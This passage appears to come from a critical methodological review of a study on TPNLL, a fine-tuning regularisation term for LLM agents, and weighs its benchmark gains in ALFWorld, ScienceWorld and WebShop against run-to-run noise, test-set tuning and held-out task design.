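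For Qwen3-8B, TPNLL raised average success from 42.5% to 47.6%. The gain was 4.5 points in ALFWorld, 6.9 in ScienceWorld and about 4 in WebShop. The next table gives the other two models' results in percent, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Model and objective | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | | | | |
| Ordinary SFT | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 32.4 ± 2.0 | 50.9 ± 5.3 | 47.1 |
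| NLL difference | 55.9 ± 1.8 | 31.9 ± 1.0 | 46.9 ± 1.0 | 44.9 |
| Margin hinge | 55.6 ± 0.8 | 27.7 ± 2.8 | 48.3 ± 1.0 | 43.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 57.2 ± 1.5 | 33.2 ± 0.8 | 44.1 ± 1.6 | 44.8 |
| TPNLL | 65.1 ± 2.8 | 37.0 ± 2.0 | 55.9 ± 1.0 | 52.7 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | |
| Ordinary SFT | 26.4 ± 2.2 | 30.2 ± 2.9 | 53.9 ± 1.0 | 36.8 |
| NLL difference | 25.9 ± 1.0 | 29.8 ± 1.0 | 55.7 ± 1.4 | 37.1 |
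| Margin hinge | 29.7 ± 0.8 | 34.0 ± 3.1 | 53.3 ± 1.0 | 39.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 26.7 ± 0.5 | 28.4 ± 1.8 | 49.2 ± 2.3 | 34.8 |
| TPNLL | 29.9 ± 1.6 | 33.2 ± 1.7 | 57.2 ± 1.0 | 40.1 |

TPNLL beat ordinary SFT for every model in every environment. With Qwen3-14B, it also beat the other three regularisation terms in every environment, and each of those terms had a lower average than ordinary SFT. Scoring responses under a second instruction is therefore not enough to improve success, and the extra computation does not explain TPNLL's gain.

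TPNLL's advantage over the other terms is much less clear with Llama. The margin hinge did slightly better than TPNLL in ScienceWorld (34.0% versus 33.2%) and almost as well in ALFWorld. TPNLL's reference ratio, which sets a separate target for each example, may therefore matter less than the Qwen3-14B results suggest.

The other terms may also have been at a disadvantage, because all four had a weight of 0.3 even though their penalties differ in size. In the worked example from the previous section, where the two costs are 0.20 and 0.24, the unlikelihood penalty is seven times as large as the TPNLL penalty. A smaller weight might have suited unlikelihood better. The comparison with ordinary SFT does not have this problem, so it is more reliable.

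### Whether the gains exceed the noise

Training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples, produce different agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment that fine-tuned one model 2,100 times, changing only the seed, and found substantial differences. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its training recipe with new seeds and found that the results varied about twice as much as suggested by the usual error bar, which is based on the test questions.

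If two methods have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ over three runs each, the standard error of the difference between their means is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{3}}$$

For Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, the gain is 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 3. With only three runs per method, the 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of the gain, from roughly −4 to +13 points. This result alone is compatible with no effect.

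The same calculation for the other agents gives the following gains and standard errors, in points. The last row is for an agent trained with RL, which uses the RL version of TPNLL as the added term.

| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, SFT | 7.2 ± 1.7 | 4.6 ± 1.6 | 5.0 ± 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 3.5 ± 1.6 | 3.0 ± 1.9 | 3.3 ± 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 12.7 ± 3.3 | 4.4 ± 4.0 | 4.1 ± 2.5 |

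Four of these nine gains exceed 2.8 standard errors: Qwen3-14B's in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, Llama's in WebShop, and the RL agent's in ALFWorld. The ScienceWorld gain is only just above that threshold.

Some of the standard errors are suspiciously small, however. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p$ in each of 256 independent episodes. Its success rate then has a standard deviation of

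$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{256}}$$

even if training produces exactly the same agent every time. For Llama with unlikelihood in ALFWorld, $p$ is about 0.267 and the formula gives 2.8 points. The published deviation is 0.5. Three results can land close together by luck, and here the chance of a deviation that small is about 3%. But the pattern holds across the whole table. The typical deviation among its 30 entries (the root mean square) is 1.9 points, where independent episodes would give about 3.0 before any variation from training. Luck is not a credible explanation for that.

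The probable reason is that every run faced the same tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score $A$ into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

The variance has two parts. Data noise comes from which test questions $x$ were drawn, and prediction noise comes from the randomness $\epsilon$ in the model's answers to the same question. Repeated runs on a fixed set of questions measure only prediction noise. In the table by Liu and colleagues, the observed variance is about 40% of what independent episodes would give. That would fit a correlation of about 0.6 between attempts at the same task, which is within the range reported for other agent tests.

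A deviation of 0.5 therefore shows that the result is repeatable on these tasks, but another sample of tasks of the same types could still give a result that differs by more than half a point. If every run had used new episodes, Llama's WebShop gain of 3.3 points would have had a standard error of about 2.5 instead of 0.8, and it would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The 6.9-point gain for Qwen3-8B in ScienceWorld is better supported. Deviations in ScienceWorld for the other two models are typically about 2.1 points, which would give a standard error of 1.7 points. Fresh episodes would contribute at most 2.6 points. The gain is more than two and a half times the larger of these two figures.

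Testing both agents on the same tasks also allows a paired comparison. *Harness the Memory* (2026) compares memory systems for agents this way on 134 ALFWorld games. Each system's 95% interval extends seven or eight points either side of its success rate, so the study also uses McNemar's test, which considers only the games where one system succeeds and the other fails. If a regularised agent completes 12 more of 256 tasks than its baseline, a gain of 4.7 points, the test's p-value depends on how many tasks only one agent completes, which the success rates don't show. The p-value is about 0.08 if there are 40 such tasks, split 26 to 14, and about 0.27 if there are 100, split 56 to 44.

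Results on individual tasks cannot replace extra training runs because, as Wang notes, a training seed affects all the answers together, so its effect does not average out over the questions. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many times a test of a given agent must be repeated for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine test runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. The same formula suggests that confirming the 4.5-point gain in ALFWorld would take about ten training runs per method instead of three.

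TPNLL outperforms the baseline in all nine SFT comparisons, and this consistency is better evidence than any single gain. If the term had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this result would be 1 in 512. The comparisons are not fully independent, since the models share test tasks and training data, but noise alone seems unlikely to favour TPNLL every time.

### How the weight was chosen

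A developer who tries several weights and reports the best one on the test tasks will overstate the gain. Liu and colleagues used the held-out tasks to measure the effect of the weight and mentioned no separate validation set, so they may have chosen 0.3 based on the test results.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks, choosing the training settings either on the test set or on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy on all five benchmarks, but usually by little compared with other sources of noise, and it barely changed the ranking of models when all of them were tuned this way. However, comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data is unfair. TPNLL's case is similar because ordinary SFT has no regularisation weight to choose, so only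 the regularised agent could benefit.

The first version of the study gives results for five weights with Qwen3-8B, which limits how large the bias could be.

| Weight | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 55.2 | 25.6 | 47.1 | 42.6 |
| 0.1 | 58.4 | 27.2 | 47.7 | 44.4 |
| 0.3 | 58.7 | 29.6 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| 0.5 | 57.8 | 29.2 | 50.1 | 45.7 |
| 0.7 | 59.8 | 27.4 | 49.2 | 45.5 |
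| 1.0 | 59.2 | 29.0 | 50.4 | 46.2 |

All five weights beat ordinary SFT in every environment, and a weight of 0.3 did not have the best average. The mean over the five weights is 45.6%, which is 0.4 points below the result for 0.3 and 3.0 points above ordinary SFT. Selecting 0.3 could therefore explain at most a small part of the gain. Results were flat above 0.1, so a developer would not have to tune the weight precisely.

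As a control, Liu and colleagues also trained agents with random replacement instructions instead of similarly worded ones, leaving everything else unchanged. This tests whether the regularisation term needs similar goals, such as "desk" in place of "shelf". It cannot show whether changing the goal matters at all, because a random instruction changes the goal too. Testing that would require replacing the original instruction with a paraphrase.

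### Results with reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B three times with the RL version of the regularisation term, which copies failed responses to other instructions, and three times without it. Each run lasted 200 updates. The table gives held-out success and source-action persistence as percentages.

| Environment | Success, RL | Success, RL with term | Persistence, base model | Persistence, RL | Persistence, RL with term |
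|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 46.7 ± 3.9 | 59.4 ± 4.2 | 1.4 | 12.6 | 8.6 |
| ScienceWorld | 22.3 ± 4.9 | 26.7 ± 4.9 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| WebShop | 70.4 ± 4.1 | 74.5 ± 1.6 | 10.0 | 34.8 | 28.4 |

The gain of 12.7 points in ALFWorld is the largest in the study. The other two are within the noise.

The regularisation term removed about a third of the rise in persistence in ALFWorld and a quarter in WebShop. It removed more than two-thirds in ScienceWorld, but there the difference was only 16 versus 7 responses out of 625. The persistence figures come from checkpoints separate from the three runs used for the success rates. They correspond to whole numbers of responses from a single agent, so they probably describe one training run per method and do not measure variation between runs.

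Besides the change of instruction, the baseline here also lacks the copies' extra training against failed responses, which might help by itself. A fairer baseline would add the same copies under their original instruction.

### What the held-out tasks cover

None of these tests puts the agent in a new environment. An agent trained in ALFWorld is tested there on new types of household task, but the kinds of room, the commands and the observation format stay the same.

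The held-out tasks also differ in how far they depart from training. In the first version of the study, Qwen3-4B trained with ordinary RL succeeded in 82% of held-in ALFWorld episodes and 44% of held-out ones, compared with 74% and 71% in WebShop. Buying a product from a new category evidently takes much the same skills as buying one from a familiar category, so the WebShop gains are weak evidence about changed goals.

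The revised comparison tables omit held-in success, so a reader cannot tell whether TPNLL helps particularly with new goals or improves performance on all tasks. They also omit the base model's success, which is needed to see how much of the held-out success came from fine-tuning. The first version reported held-in results for RL, where adding TPNLL raised success by 2 to 5 points in all six combinations of model and environment. Held-out success rose by 3 to 7 points in five of the six, and by 18 points for Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld. Outside that one case, TPNLL helped almost as much on held-in tasks as on held-out ones.

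### Whether higher task sensitivity caused the gains

With TPNLL, persistence rose more slowly during SFT and success was higher at the end. The slower rise could plausibly have contributed to the higher success, because persistence would clearly hurt performance on some held-out tasks. Liu and colleagues describe an agent trained on heating food that sometimes went to the microwave when told to cool it. When asked directly, the same model correctly answered that a microwave is no use for cooling. An agent that acted on the word "cool" would avoid this mistake.

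A rough calculation shows how much of the RL gain in ALFWorld lower persistence could explain. Suppose that an episode contains $k$ steps where the agent might repeat an old action, that it does so at the rate in the replacement test, and that every such mistake is fatal. The term would then multiply success by

$$\left(\frac{1-0.086}{1-0.126}\right)^k \approx 1.046^k$$

An episode in which the agent picks up one object and puts it down has two such steps, so success would rise from 46.7% to about 51%. An episode with two objects has four, so success would rise to about 56%. Actual success was 59.4%, with a standard error of 3.3 points on the gain. Lower persistence could therefore account for much of the improvement, but only on generous assumptions, because agents can correct many mistakes and the history in an ordinary episode does not conflict with the goal as it does in the replacement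 test.

The results across environments give little support to the causal account. Persistence fell more in WebShop than in ALFWorld (6.4 points against 4.0), but success rose less (4.1 points against 12.7). Three environments are too few to establish a relationship, and a wrong action may do more harm in one environment than in another.

The term could raise success without making the agent more sensitive to the goal. TPNLL also rewards a closer fit to the recorded responses, which might improve the agent's skill at the task. The held-in gains are consistent with this, but an agent that reads its goal more carefully should also do better on familiar tasks.

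The gains probably do not come only from the agent restating its goal more faithfully. In the first version of the study, Liu and colleagues left the restated task out of the penalty, and average success still rose by 3.4 points. The penalty must have affected another part of the response, either the later reasoning or the action.
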